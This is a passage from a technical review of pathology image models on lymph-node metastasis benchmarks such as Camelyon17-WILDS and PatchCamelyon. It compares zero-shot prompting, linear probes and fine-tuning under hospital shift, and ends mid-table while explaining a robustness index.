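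PathGen-CLIP's score dropped at a hospital that supplied 34,904 patches and rose at one that supplied 85,054. These are the sizes of the WILDS validation and test sets, and *Accuracy on the Line* (2021) also gives 85,054 for the test hospital. The model therefore failed at centre 1, where the 2021 baseline networks averaged 84.9%, and did well at centre 2, where they averaged 70.3%. Koh and colleagues chose centre 2 for its unusual appearance, but it was easier for PathGen-CLIP than the three reference hospitals. Its images were no closer to the reference images than centre 1's, and on one of Guan and Zhou's measures they were twice as far away.

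Part of the contrast could come from the tumours. WILDS keeps nearly all tumour patches, so their number roughly reflects the area of outlined tumour. The ten slides from the validation hospital (centre 1) have about 17,500, against 42,500 for the test hospital's ten. Smaller deposits have more edge for their area, and a patch on the edge counts as tumour even if only one pixel of its centre lies inside the outline. But this would make centre 1 harder for every model, and the 2021 networks did better there than at the test hospital, unlike Siddique and colleagues' convolutional network.

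Unlike a network trained on labelled slides, PathGen-CLIP compares each patch with a direction derived from captions, most of them written for slides in The Cancer Genome Atlas, an American archive of many cancer types. The two kinds of model probably rely on different image features, and a change of hospital can alter one set without altering the other. Guan and Zhou's experiment doesn't identify which feature failed at centre 1.

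The agreement among batches, from 0.23 to 0.25, is limited evidence that the result is stable. The twenty batches of 5,000 make 100,000 draws from centre 1's 34,904 patches, so a typical patch appears in about three batches. All the batches also come from the same ten slides, so the narrow range doesn't show how much the result would change with ten other slides.

PathGen-CLIP's training did not include any Camelyon17 slides, so familiar slides don't inflate its reference AUC the way they inflate the in-distribution scores of networks trained on the benchmark. Its drop at centre 1 is a difference between hospitals that were equally new to the model.

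### The scanner labels

Guan and Zhou attribute the changes in the images to staining and scanners. They list a 3DHistech Pannoramic scanner for all three reference hospitals, a Hamamatsu for the hospital with the drop and a Philips for the hospital with the rise.

The slide collection's documentation contradicts this pairing if the WILDS training hospitals are Radboud, Rijnstate and LabPON, as the order of the centres and the file sizes suggest. The reference set would then mix 3DHistech and Philips images.

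On that reading, PathGen-CLIP's score dropped to its lowest at Canisius-Wilhelmina, whose slides went through the same scanner as those of two reference hospitals, and rose to its highest at Utrecht, the only hospital with a Hamamatsu scanner. The scanner could not then explain the drop, which would leave staining, tissue preparation and the patients as possible causes. Tomar and colleagues group the centres as Guan and Zhou do, and no published list settles the matter, so the scanner labels are best treated as unconfirmed and probably wrong.

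### Why PatchCamelyon scores don't measure hospital shift

Most published zero-shot scores for lymph-node tumour come from PatchCamelyon, not Camelyon17-WILDS. The two are easy to confuse. *THUNDER* (Marza, Fillioux and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark of 23 foundation models, lists them as separate datasets, but both contain breast-cancer patches 96 pixels wide at ten-fold magnification. PatchCamelyon has 327,680 patches cut from CAMELYON16, whose slides come from Radboud and Utrecht.

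A network trained on PatchCamelyon is tested on patches from the same two hospitals as its training patches, so its score measures performance only at hospitals it was trained on. A zero-shot model isn't trained on slides from either hospital, so its PatchCamelyon score does measure how it handles slides it hasn't trained on. But the score pools both hospitals. An accuracy of 89% could mean 89% at each hospital, or 98% at one and 80% at the other if they supplied equal numbers of patches. The pooled score doesn't show the difference between the two hospitals' accuracies, which is the hospital shift.

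The table gives zero-shot accuracies in per cent from Sun and colleagues' 2024 comparison, which used the prompt "a H&E image of" followed by the class name. Random guessing scores 50% on PatchCamelyon. The last column is the average over nine pathology datasets, including PatchCamelyon. Most of the others have more than two classes.

| Model | Image-text pairs used in training | PatchCamelyon | Average of nine datasets |
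|---|---|---|---|
| PathGen-CLIP | 1.6 million from archived slides, then 700,000 from older collections | 89.2 | 74.3 |
| PathGen-CLIP-L, a larger version | the same | 88.2 | 79.7 |
| BiomedCLIP | 15 million from scientific articles | 84.0 | 52.9 |
| PathCLIP | about 207,000 from PubMed and textbooks | 72.5 | 66.2 |
| QuiltNet | about 769,000 from teaching videos | 58.7 | 58.9 |
| CLIP | 400 million from the web | 53.9 | 40.6 |
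| PLIP | about 208,000 from Twitter | 51.8 | 58.6 |

These scores are two years old, and newer pathology models have appeared since. The ranking also calls for caution, because a model can score well above or below its usual level on a single dataset with a single pair of prompts. PLIP, a pathology model, does worse here than general-purpose CLIP. BiomedCLIP, which *BiomedCLIP* (2023) presents as a model for all of biomedicine, comes third on PatchCamelyon but has a lower nine-dataset average than PLIP.

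*Mitigating Class-Tail Undercoverage in Medical Vision-Language Models under Clinical Shift* (2026) reports 62% accuracy for BiomedCLIP on the WILDS test hospital, against 43% for CLIP and 50% for PubMedCLIP, a version of CLIP adapted to medical images. BiomedCLIP scored 84.0% in Sun and colleagues' test, but that test used different prompts and slides, so the drop can't be attributed to the hospital alone.

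PathGen-CLIP's high PatchCamelyon score also fits what Guan and Zhou found. If the centre numbers follow the organisers' order, PatchCamelyon's slides came from centre 0, which is part of the reference set, and centre 2, where the AUC rose, but not from the hospital where the model failed. Someone who chose PathGen-CLIP for its 89.2% on PatchCamelyon would have had no warning of an AUC of 0.71 or less at a third hospital in the same country.

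### Rewording the diagnosis

Hospitals also word diagnoses differently. One pathologist writes "nodal metastatic carcinoma" and another writes "lymph node with metastatic carcinoma", and a zero-shot classifier turns the two phrases into different vectors. Cheng and colleagues built PathLang to measure how much this matters, changing the text while keeping the slides and labels the same.

Six board-certified pathologists from two countries wrote and checked the wordings. Every class in every dataset has five paraphrases and four versions of increasing length, from a bare label to a full sentence in the style of a pathology report. The reviewers removed details that a pathologist can't confirm from a slide. For example, they changed "metastatic breast carcinoma in lymph node" to "metastatic carcinoma involving lymph node" because a pathologist can't tell from the H&E image alone where the cancer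 began.

Cheng and colleagues tested nine vision-language models on five collections of whole slides. These included 399 slides from CAMELYON16, which they sorted into normal and metastasis, and 499 from CAMELYON17, which they sorted into negative, isolated tumour cells, micrometastasis and macrometastasis. For each prompt, the program ranks a slide's patches by similarity to the prompt, keeps a fixed share of them (between 1% and 50%, but at least ten patches), and averages their embeddings. The slide gets the label whose prompt is closest to the average of the patches selected for it. Another setting averages all the patches for every prompt.

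The published scores overstate the models' accuracy because Cheng and colleagues report each model at the setting that scored highest on the test slides. A hospital without labels couldn't choose a setting this way.

Even so, the models did poorly with the standard wording. Their accuracies on CAMELYON16 ranged from 40.2% to 63.9%. About 60% of those slides are normal, so calling every slide normal would score about 60%, and calling every slide cancerous about 40%. The AUCs ranged from 0.46 to 0.62. These may be somewhat underestimated, because the ranking uses only each slide's similarity to the metastasis prompt, so the effect of a slide-wide colour change no longer cancels out.

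Image embeddings can contain information about tumour even when zero-shot scores are poor. Sun and colleagues trained a small network to combine PathGen-CLIP's frozen patch embeddings into one prediction for each slide, and it reached an AUC of 0.969 on CAMELYON16. With text prompts and no added training, PathGen-CLIP had an AUC of 0.556 in PathLang. The test slides were not identical, but that can't explain such a large gap. Choosing patches by their similarity to each prompt may add to the problem. A node with one small metastasis still contains thousands of normal patches, so some will always match the normal prompt well.

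The table shows percentage accuracy on CAMELYON16 under the five paraphrases. The last column is the share of slides given the same label under all five. KEEP is a pathology model published in 2026.

| Model | Wording 1 | Wording 2 | Wording 3 | Wording 4 | Wording 5 | Same label every time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| KEEP | 62.8 | 62.6 | 59.8 | 60.8 | 61.3 | 78.1 |
| CONCH | 42.0 | 40.2 | 39.7 | 44.0 | 40.2 | 72.4 |
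| PathGen-CLIP | 60.7 | 42.1 | 59.4 | 60.9 | 60.2 | 10.8 |
| BiomedCLIP | 42.6 | 59.9 | 51.4 | 41.4 | 59.9 | 0.0 |
| QuiltNet | 40.2 | 44.0 | 59.8 | 58.5 | 40.2 | 0.0 |

BiomedCLIP and QuiltNet gave no slide the same label under all five wordings. Their accuracies jump between about 40%, the score for calling every slide cancerous, and about 60%, the score for calling every slide normal. The most likely explanation is the shared term m · w. Each paraphrase changes w, which moves the slides' scores together to one side of zero, so nearly all of the slides change label at once. The models didn't separate the slides well under any wording, and rewording mostly changed which label they gave to nearly all of them.

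The same reasoning makes the good results less impressive. CONCH labelled 72.4% of slides consistently, but its accuracy stayed close to 40%, which suggests that it called most slides cancerous whatever the wording. KEEP was the steadiest of the nine models, but its accuracy was at most three percentage points higher than it would have been if it had called every slide normal. Cheng and colleagues also calculated a stability score that corrects for chance, where 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no more agreement than chance. On CAMELYON16, KEEP scored 0.225 and CONCH scored −0.026.

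Accuracy varied more on CAMELYON17. PathGen-CLIP scored 26.5%, 58.5%, 10.6%, 14.0% and 57.9% on the five paraphrases. KEEP scored between 57% and 67% on four of them and 12.0% on the fifth, which described a negative node as "No metastatic tumor in lymph node". KEEP possibly scored so low there because the phrase consists mostly of words for cancer, and text encoders of this kind often give too little weight to "no". But all four class prompts changed together, so the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of that phrase.

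Prompt length also mattered, with opposite effects on MUSK and CONCH. On CAMELYON17, MUSK scored 62.7% with bare labels and 10.6% with the long descriptions, while CONCH scored 11.8% with bare labels and 67.3% with the long descriptions. A hospital therefore couldn't assume that more detailed prompts would improve a model's score.

The four-way task on CAMELYON17 is a hard test of this method. Its classes differ in the size of the largest deposit, but a patch a tenth of a millimetre wide can't show whether the tumour continues for two more millimetres, and averaging the patch embeddings discards their positions. Some of the instability therefore comes from the input, which lacks the information needed to measure deposits. The two-way task on CAMELYON16 doesn't require this measurement, so its results are better evidence about tumour detection.

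### Averaging several prompts

A common remedy, which helped CLIP on everyday photographs, is to write several prompts for each class and average their vectors. Cheng and colleagues averaged between one and nine randomly chosen wordings and compared the accuracy with that of a single random wording.

Averaging all nine wordings raised MUSK's accuracy on CAMELYON17 from 27.2% to about 60% but lowered PathGen-CLIP's from 29.8% to about 8%. On CAMELYON16, BiomedCLIP rose from 52.0% to about 60% and QuiltNet fell from 47.2% to about 40%, which are again the scores a model would get by giving every slide the same answer. Averaging removed the variation between wordings, but it left each model with one fixed w, and for some models that w misclassified almost every slide.

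The instability doesn't depend on how the program selects patches. Cheng and colleagues repeated the paraphrase test with the plain average of all patches, and the labels agreed less often than expected by chance in 35 of the 45 combinations of model and dataset, compared with 31 when they used the top 1% of patches.

PathLang's wordings come from experts who deliberately varied the language, so they don't show how often real reports differ this much. A hospital that used one fixed prompt would avoid day-to-day swings from changes in wording, but it would still have to choose that prompt without labels. PathLang also doesn't split its CAMELYON results by hospital, so they don't show whether a wording that works in Nijmegen also works in Utrecht.

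That second question bears on Guan and Zhou's result, which rests on one model and one pair of prompts. A different pair might have produced the drop at centre 2 instead of centre 1, or made it smaller. Repeating their comparison with PathLang's wordings would help show whether the model or the prompts caused the drop. If it persisted at centre 1 under every wording, the cause would be how the model embeds that hospital's images, but if it appeared under only some wordings, the prompts would be at least partly responsible.

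### Prompts fitted to labelled patches

Results on the WILDS patches also suggest that the prompts affect the scores. *BiomedXPro* (2025), which presents an automatic search for better prompt pairs, reports a zero-shot macro-F1 of 41.93% for BiomedCLIP on an unseen hospital. A class's F1 score combines the share of its patches that the model finds with the share of the model's predictions of that class that are correct, and macro-F1 averages the scores of the two classes. On balanced patches, random guessing scores about 50% and putting every patch in the same class scores 33%.

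That score is inconsistent with the 62% accuracy that BiomedCLIP reached at the WILDS test hospital in the 2026 comparison. On balanced patches, a model with 62% accuracy has a macro-F1 of at least 55%, however its errors are split between the two classes. Since the model was the same, the prompts are a likely cause of the difference, though the samples of patches may also have differed.

*BiomedXPro* also reports scores for methods that use a few labelled patches to adjust the prompt. The best known, CoOp, replaces the words around the class name with trainable vectors and leaves the image and text encoders unchanged. CoCoOp also adapts those vectors to each image, and BiomedCoOp is a version made for biomedical models. The scores are macro-F1 in per cent, after training on labelled patches from three hospitals and testing on a fourth.

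| Labelled patches per class | CoOp | CoCoOp | BiomedCoOp |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 78.79 | 76.43 | 53.15 |
| 2 | 70.76 | 66.13 | 61.06 |
| 4 | 74.15 | 75.19 | 58.69 |
| 8 | 84.25 | 85.13 | 63.46 |
| 16 | 88.47 | 86.88 | 56.94 |

Trained on 32 labelled patches in total, CoOp more than doubled the zero-shot score at a hospital that had contributed none of them. CoOp does not change the image encoder, so BiomedCLIP's patch embeddings must already have separated tumour from normal tissue there, and the hand-written prompts gave a poor w. The scores are noisy when there are few labels. For example, two patches per class did worse than one under both CoOp and CoCoOp. BiomedCoOp gained little from extra labels, so how a method adjusts its prompts matters as much as the labels.

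A method that uses labelled patches to choose or tune its prompts is no longer zero-shot, and its classifier weights w can favour the hospitals that supplied the labels. CoOp tunes its prompts this way, but its w must still be built from the text encoder's outputs. A linear probe uses no text and fits w directly to the labelled patches.

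## Linear probes: training one layer on frozen features

Like a zero-shot classifier, a linear probe multiplies a patch's embedding z by a weight vector w. It then adds a number b, also fitted to the labelled patches, which sets the threshold:

p(tumour) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(w · z + b)))

The probe's sigmoid function turns any number into a probability. Because the encoder stays fixed, a developer can run it over the patches once, store the embeddings and train many probes on them with little computation. In *PRISM*, a benchmark of eight foundation models, Koyun (2026) spent about 15 hours of graphics-processor time computing embeddings for six datasets, then trained 864 probes in under 30 minutes on one ordinary processor.

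### Fitting the weights

Training looks for the w and b that make this quantity as small as possible over N labelled patches, where y is 1 for tumour and 0 for normal:

loss = −(1/N) Σ [y · log p + (1 − y) · log(1 − p)] + λ‖w‖²

The first part is the cross-entropy. A tumour patch given a probability of 0.9 adds 0.11 to the sum, and one given 0.1 adds 2.3, so confident mistakes add the most. The second part is a penalty on long weight vectors, and λ sets its strength.

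Ignoring the penalty, each training step moves w by the average of (y − p)z over the patches. This adds the embeddings of missed tumour patches to w and subtracts those of falsely flagged normal patches. If w starts at zero, every p starts at 0.5, so with equal numbers of tumour and normal patches, the first step points from the average normal embedding towards the average tumour embedding. Later steps depend mostly on the patches that the probe still gets wrong or scores near 0.5.

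A probe has one weight for each number in the embedding, plus a bias b. That makes 513 trained parameters for CONCH, 1,025 for UNI and 2,561 for Virchow2, while UNI's own 307 million parameters stay frozen.

A linear probe can overfit even with so few parameters. With d numbers per embedding, it can fit any labelling of d + 1 patches unless their embeddings all lie in one hyperplane. Koyun's smallest Camelyon17 training sets had 140 patches, so a perfect training score using UNI's 1,024 numbers would not show that the probe works on new patches. Many different weight vectors w fit such a set, and making any of them longer lowers the cross-entropy further, so the loss has no minimum. The penalty favours a short w. Stopping early has a similar effect, because w starts short and grows during training.

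Developers usually choose the penalty or the stopping point by testing several settings on patches held out of training. Marza and colleagues choose the learning rate and the penalty on a validation set. Kumar, Shen and colleagues (2022), in *How to Fine-Tune Vision Models with SGD*, tried regularisation values from 10⁻⁷ to 100. Koyun kept one setting throughout, then varied it over a ten-thousandfold range on three other tissue datasets. The ranking of models by AUC hardly changed, but the ranking by calibration (how well the predicted probabilities match the true frequencies) became almost unrelated to the original.

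The held-out patches used to choose a probe's settings matter as much as the list of settings tried. On Camelyon17-WILDS, the in-distribution validation patches come from the training slides, so selecting on them favours probes that fit those slides closely. Patches from another hospital would be a better guide, but using them requires that hospital's labels.

### Why labels can find a direction that words miss

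A probe can use any direction in the embedding space as its weight vector, while a text encoder can only produce those that some pair of sentences gives. In the invented example below, each embedding has two numbers. The prompts give w = (1, 0), and training on the labels gives w = (0, 1) with b = −0.15.

| Patch | Embedding | Prompt score | Probe score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tumour 1 | (0.9, 0.3) | 0.9 | +0.15 |
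| Tumour 2 | (0.8, 0.2) | 0.8 | +0.05 |
| Normal 1 | (0.9, 0.1) | 0.9 | −0.05 |
| Normal 2 | (0.8, 0.0) | 0.8 | −0.15 |

The second number in each embedding separates the classes perfectly, but the score from the prompts doesn't depend on it and has an AUC of 0.5. Subtracting the average normal embedding from the average tumour embedding gives the probe's direction, (0, 0.2).

The same example shows how a probe can fail at a new hospital. The hospital shift changes the probe's scores only through its component along w. If a different stain lowers the first number of every patch by 0.1, the scores don't change, but if it lowers the second number by 0.1, the probe misses the second tumour patch.

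Training on labels from several hospitals also steers the probe away from some of the bad directions. A single bias b can cancel one hospital's average score but not three different averages, so training favours a weight vector w along which the three hospitals look similar. This protects the probe only against the kinds of difference found among those hospitals. Embeddings also carry information about which hospital a slide came from, and the probe can use it when it correlates with the label.

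Albastaki, Sohail and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Resolution Pathology-Language Pre-training Model with Text-Guided Visual Representation*, tested three vision-language models on PatchCamelyon, both zero-shot and with a linear probe. One was their own MR-PLIP, trained on 34 million patches at four magnifications with machine-written descriptions. The figures are F1 scores in per cent, averaged over the two classes and weighted by class size. The zero-shot column combines several prompts per class.

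| Model | Zero-shot | Linear probe |
|---|---|---|
| MR-PLIP | 63.5 | 96.1 |
| QuiltNet | 59.2 | 83.1 |
| CONCH | 57.8 | 86.9 |

The probe gained 24 to 33 points. Some of the gain may come from familiarity with the hospitals, because PatchCamelyon's training and test patches come from the same two hospitals.

CLIP gives a comparison without that advantage. It scored 43% zero-shot at the WILDS test hospital in the 2026 comparison described earlier, which is worse than guessing. Kumar and colleagues trained a probe on the frozen features of one version of CLIP, using labels from only the three training hospitals, and it reached 92.6% at the test hospital. The two CLIP versions may differ in size, but that is unlikely to explain a gap of almost 50 points. Although CLIP was built for everyday photographs, its features already separated tumour from normal tissue along some direction that the prompts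 did not capture.

### Scores on Camelyon17-WILDS

Published probe scores follow different protocols, and the most important difference is which hospitals supplied the labels.

In 2025 the company Bioptimus published scores for its own model, H-optimus-1, and several competitors. It trained each probe on 370,900 patches and tested it on the 85,054 patches from the test hospital. The training total is exactly the size of the official training set plus both validation sets, so the probes had labels from four hospitals instead of three. The test hospital was still new to them, so the scores do measure performance under hospital shift, but the test is easier than the benchmark intends.

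Bioptimus chose the learning rate and the number of training steps by five-fold cross-validation, which trains on four-fifths of the patches and evaluates on the held-out fifth, five times over. If patches from the same slide were assigned to folds at random, overlapping patches would end up in both the training and held-out data, and cross-validation would favour probes that fit the training slides too closely.

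Albastaki and colleagues used the dataset's own training and test splits. Koyun set a harder task by training each probe on patches from one hospital and testing it on another, for all 20 ordered pairs of the five hospitals. Each hospital contributed 20,000 patches, half of them tumour, and the training sets ranged from 140 to 14,000 patches.

The table gives accuracy for the four-hospital probes, balanced accuracy (the mean of sensitivity and specificity) for the official split, and AUC averaged over all pairs and training sizes for the single-hospital probes. Scores are therefore comparable only within a column.

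| Model | Four hospitals, accuracy (%) | Official split, balanced accuracy (%) | One hospital, AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| H-optimus-1 | 99.1 | – | – |
| UNI2-h | 98.8 | – | – |
| Virchow2 | 98.6 | – | 0.995 |
| H-optimus-0 | 98.6 | – | 0.992 |
| UNI | – | 98.3 | 0.994 |
| MR-PLIP | – | 97.5 | – |
| Phikon-v2 | 97.2 | – | – |
| Virchow | – | 97.1 | – |
| Prov-GigaPath | 96.8 | – | 0.992 |
| CTransPath | – | 96.0 | – |
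| Midnight | – | – | 0.989 |
| REMEDIS | – | 92.6 | – |
| CONCH | – | 91.1 | 0.984 |
| CHIEF | – | 90.1 | – |
| QuiltNet | – | 86.1 | – |
| PLIP | – | – | 0.966 |
| CLIP | – | – | 0.849 |

A network trained from scratch does far worse than a linear probe on a pathology model. *Transfer Calibrated Prediction Powered Inference* (2026) repeated the WILDS baseline on the three training hospitals and reported accuracies of 96.6% on in-distribution patches, 78.7% at the validation hospital and 67.3% at the test hospital. Every pathology model in the accuracy columns exceeds 67.3% by at least 18 points, with at most a few thousand trained weights.

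The middle column should be read with caution. The WILDS test set has two classes of equal size, so weighted F1 can't be higher than balanced accuracy. Albastaki and colleagues report a higher F1 for four of the eight models: CONCH (92.5%), CHIEF (92.2%), QuiltNet (87.7%) and MR-PLIP (98.0%). These four results either come from a different selection of patches or contain an error. UNI scores 98.3% on both metrics, which is consistent with the standard test set.

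The training settings can also lower a probe's score. Bioptimus found that CONCH's probe needed a range of learning rates up to 0.5 to finish training, compared with up to 0.01 for the other models. A benchmark that used one range for every model could make CONCH's features look worse than they are.

The single-hospital results are the best evidence that pathology features carry over to other hospitals. Virchow2 averaged 0.995 across the six training sizes, so it must have scored at least about 0.97 with the smallest, 140 patches from one hospital. Siddique and colleagues' network, trained from scratch on three hospitals, stayed below 0.77 at both unseen ones. General-purpose CLIP was much less reliable than the pathology models, with an average AUC below 0.85 on 8 of the 20 hospital pairs.

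However, a high AUC doesn't guarantee a usable threshold. Koyun grouped the predictions by predicted probability and measured the average gap between that probability and the actual share of tumour patches. Averaged over the models, this gap varied about twice as much with the test hospital as with the training hospital. It also shrank by 0.149 on average when the training set grew from 140 patches to 14,000, so extra labels from one hospital generally improved the probabilities at another. The exceptions were mostly CLIP probes, on hospital pairs where they transferred badly.

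### Overlap with pre-training data

Exposure to test images during pre-training may have raised REMEDIS's score in Chen and colleagues' kidney-cancer test, and it could raise probe scores on Camelyon17-WILDS too.

UNI's result suggests that high scores don't depend on such overlap. None of its pre-training slides came from CAMELYON, and its probe still reached 98.3%. Midnight's pre-training slides came from The Cancer Genome Atlas and the Netherlands Cancer Institute, which isn't one of the five centres.

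Outsiders can't check whether the largest models were trained on slides from the benchmark's hospitals. Bioptimus describes H-optimus-1's training set as proprietary, with more than a million slides from over 4,000 clinical centres. A collection that broad could include slides from one of the five Dutch hospitals, or slides prepared in a very similar way. Such overlap would be useful in a product for those hospitals, but the benchmark would no longer measure performance at an unfamiliar hospital.

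### Fine-tuning the whole encoder

Before the large pathology models, the best results on Camelyon17-WILDS came from fine-tuning general models. Fine-tuning almost always fits the training hospitals better than a probe does, but it can damage features that would have worked at other hospitals.

Fine-tuning can damage the encoder's features from the first training steps. Developers usually replace the model's last layer with a new one whose weights w are random. For each patch, training pushes the embedding z in the direction (y − p)w, where y is the label (1 for tumour, 0 for normal) and p is the predicted probability of tumour. Tumour patches therefore move along w and normal patches move the opposite way. While w is still random, the encoder changes to suit an arbitrary direction. The changes are also fitted only to the training hospitals' images, with no check on how they affect images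 with another stain.

Kumar and colleagues compared three ways of fine-tuning CLIP on the three training hospitals. Stochastic gradient descent (SGD) changes every layer at the same learning rate. AdamW divides each weight's step by a running measure of its recent gradients, so weights with persistently large gradients move less. The third method uses SGD but freezes the model's first layer, which cuts the image into small squares and turns each into a vector. The table gives accuracy in per cent for two sizes of CLIP.

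| Method | ViT-B/16, training hospitals | ViT-B/16, test hospital | ViT-L/14, training hospitals | ViT-L/14, test hospital |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe | 96.1 | 92.6 | – | – |
| SGD | 99.4 | 86.8 | 99.4 | 83.2 |
| AdamW | 99.5 | 95.7 | 99.6 | 95.9 |
| SGD, first layer frozen | 99.5 | 94.3 | 99.6 | 96.5 |
| Probe, then SGD with first layer frozen | 99.4 | 96.0 | – | – |

On the smaller model, plain SGD scored 3.3 points higher than the probe at the training hospitals but 5.8 points lower at the test hospital. The larger CLIP gained 13.3 points at the test hospital when Kumar and colleagues froze its first layer. That layer holds less than 1% of the parameters, but its gradients were much larger than the other layers' in the models where SGD did badly, so SGD changed it most.

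Accuracy on the training hospitals did not reveal how much the methods differed at the test hospital. For the larger CLIP, it was 99.4% with SGD and 99.6% with the other two methods, but test-hospital scores differed by up to 13 points. AdamW did not help every model. It lowered the test-hospital score of one transformer pre-trained on labelled photographs from 92.6% to 87.9%.

Training a probe first and then fine-tuning gave 96.0% on the smaller CLIP, the best result in the table for that size. This order avoids starting from a random w, because w already points in a useful direction when the encoder begins to change.

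The advice reverses if the new hospital can supply labels. Lee, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *Surgical Fine-Tuning Improves Adaptation to Distribution Shifts*, trained CLIP on the original hospitals and then tuned parts of it on a small labelled set from the new one. CLIP scored 86.2% without this second step. Tuning only the last layer gave 90.1%, tuning everything 92.3%, and tuning only the first layer 95.6%.

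Both results are consistent with the hospitals differing mainly in colour and lighting, which the first layer handles. When training includes only the old hospitals, changing that layer fits the model to their colours. When labels from the new hospital are available, the layer can learn to convert that hospital's colours into a form the rest of the network can already process.

Since 2022, the choice of pre-trained model has often turned out to matter more than the training method. Naganuma, Hataya and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned 100 models in *An Empirical Study of Pre-trained Model Selection* and found that larger models with more pre-training data generally did better on unfamiliar data. On four everyday-image datasets, a better model raised accuracy by up to 22.7 points over the best specialised training method. Camelyon17-WILDS fits this pattern, since UNI's probe, with 1,025 trained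 weights, scored higher than the best fine-tuned CLIP of 2022.

LoRA is a lighter form of fine-tuning that leaves the original weights alone and trains small added matrices. Marza and colleagues applied it to six pathology models on two other tissue datasets, and it beat the linear probe in 10 of 12 cases, by up to 7.6 points of F1. Those tests didn't hold out a hospital, so they don't show whether the gain would hold under a change of stain or scanner. Developers also use LoRA to make the encoder less sensitive to such changes before they train a probe. In *Contrastive fine-tuning against stain and scanner bias improves robustness and downstream performance* (2026), this raised Phikon-v2's average probe score across Marza and colleagues' datasets from 79.7 to 81.4.

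### What a score near 99% can rank

The top two models in Bioptimus's table differ by 0.3 percentage points, or about 255 of the 85,054 test patches. Each patch is labelled by its central square, and 255 of these squares would fit in a spot of tissue half a millimetre across. Label noise can be this large. If an annotator had drawn the outline of one round 2 mm metastasis 30 micrometres further in, about 200 patches would have changed label.

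The standard deviation of 0.000 that Bioptimus reports for both models reflects only the effect of retraining the probe, not of testing on other slides. If the ten test slides provide as much information as about 100 independent patches, as estimated earlier, the margin of error at 99% accuracy is roughly two points, which covers most of the range from Prov-GigaPath to H-optimus-1. Comparing two models on the same slides is more precise, but only if the published results include each slide's errors.

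Koyun found that most of each hospital's tumour patches come from two or three of its ten or so slides. When he tried splitting a hospital's data by whole slides, the share of tumour patches in the resulting sets ranged from 0.1% to 83%. A model's sensitivity at the test hospital may therefore depend largely on two or three tumours.

Significance tests can hide this problem. Marza and colleagues compare each pair of models with a binomial test on individual patches, which treats the patches as independent. Suppose that on 1,000 patches exactly one of two models is right, and the better model is right on 628 of them. The test puts that result eight standard errors from a tie, even if all 1,000 patches came from the same slide.

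The top-ranked model differs between benchmarks. Marza and colleagues report F1 scores on Camelyon17-WILDS of 98.7% for H-optimus-0 and 98.2% for H-optimus-1, while Bioptimus ranks H-optimus-1, its newer model, first. Marza and colleagues list 302,436 patches for the dataset, which is the size of the three-hospital training set. H-optimus-0 scores almost the same there as it did with the four hospitals Bioptimus used, so the extra hospital probably made little difference for this model.

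Larger gaps between models are more trustworthy. CLIP and PLIP came last among Koyun's eight models on both Camelyon17 and PatchCamelyon, and CLIP still trailed on average across 20 pairs of hospitals. The benchmark can still separate general-purpose models from good pathology models, but it can't reliably rank the best five or six. Marza and colleagues warn that heavy use of the standard patch datasets could cause this kind of saturation.

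A score of 99% on these patches also leaves much of the clinical task untested. A tumour-free slide with 100 square millimetres of tissue holds about 110,000 central squares, so a probe that wrongly flags 1% of normal patches would raise about 1,100 false alarms on it. A real deposit 0.2 mm across covers only about 33 squares. UNI's probe classifies 98.3% of the benchmark's patches correctly, yet Ahmed and Namira's UNI-based classifier did much worse on whole slides that contained only isolated tumour cells.

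## How models encode the hospital a slide came from

A linear probe on UNI's frozen embeddings can recognise tumour at a hospital that supplied none of its training labels. Another simple classifier, also using UNI embeddings, can tell Radboud patches from Utrecht patches with 99.9% accuracy. Nearly all pathology foundation models give similar results on both tasks. The hospital information does most harm when hospital and diagnosis are correlated in the labelled training data, because the classifier can then use the hospital to predict the diagnosis.

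### Why pre-training keeps stain and scanner

Self-supervised training rewards a network for matching two altered copies of a patch and telling different patches apart. The copies share many cells, but also the section's thickness, the scanner's sharpness and much of the stain. A feature that records thickness, sharpness or stain therefore helps match the copies. It also helps tell patches from different hospitals apart, because these properties differ between hospitals. If a training batch held equal numbers of patches from ten hospitals, identifying a patch's hospital would by itself rule out 90% of the batch as possible matches.

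Random recolouring makes the stain a less reliable clue to the hospital, but it leaves blur, thickness and scanner noise in place. Many recolouring recipes also come from work on everyday photographs and may not match how real stains vary. The training objective does not separate biological differences from differences in laboratory technique. Grisi, van der Laak and Litjens (2026) similarly argue in *A distributional robustness margin for pathology foundation models* that training rewards any structure that recurs in the images, including the effects of a laboratory's technique, which appear on every slide it produces.

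### Reading the hospital from an embedding

In *Do Histopathological Foundation Models Eliminate Batch Effects?*, Kömen, Dippel and colleagues (2024) ran nine pathology models on CAMELYON16 patches, about 50,000 each from Radboud and Utrecht. They trained classifiers to predict the hospital, keeping each patient's patches in either the training or the test data. Linear probes on all nine models' embeddings were almost always right. Accuracy stayed above 97% for most models after standard colour correction.

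Probes on most of the models also exceeded 90% at identifying which of five sources a lung-cancer slide came from, a harder task than telling apart two hospitals with different scanners. For UNI and Phikon, the ten directions along which the lung embeddings varied most held nearly all the hospital information that a nearest-neighbour classifier could use. Hospital differences are therefore among the largest differences between embeddings, so a later classifier can easily pick them up. The study didn't separate the effects of stain, scanner and tissue handling, and some of the hospital signature may reflect real differences between the hospitals' patients.

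de Jong, Marcus and Teuwen (2025), in *Current Pathology Foundation Models are unrobust to Medical Center Differences*, found the same pattern in ten models. Their 2,000 patches covered five cancer types from five medical centres. Logistic regression on the embeddings named the centre with 93% to 99% accuracy and the cancer type with 69% to 83%. The two tasks aren't equally hard, because some patches show too little to identify the organ, while every patch carries its laboratory's stain.

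The largest study, *Towards Robust Foundation Models for Digital Pathology* (Kömen, de Jong and colleagues, 2025; published in *Nature Communications* in June 2026), introduced a public benchmark called PathoROB. It tests 20 models on four datasets with about 100,000 patches, 28 biological classes and 34 medical centres. BIFOLD, the Berlin research institute that led the work, reports that linear probes identified the hospital with 88% to 98% accuracy.

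These accuracies show that the hospital information is present, but not how much it affects the distances between patches. The 2024 study measured the distance from one tumour patch to thousands of others. Tumour patches from the other hospital were about as far away as normal patches from the same hospital. One reference patch is weak evidence, but the robustness index repeats the comparison over a whole dataset.

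### The robustness index, with ten neighbours

The index measures whether patches with similar embeddings share biology or only share a hospital. It takes a set of patches with known tissue labels and hospitals and finds the closest embeddings to each patch. Suppose that the patch in question shows tumour and comes from Utrecht, and that its ten nearest neighbours are these:

| Tissue | Hospital | Neighbours |
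|---|---|---|
| Tumour | Utrecht | 4 |
| Tumour | Radboud | 2 |
| Normal | Utrecht | 3 |
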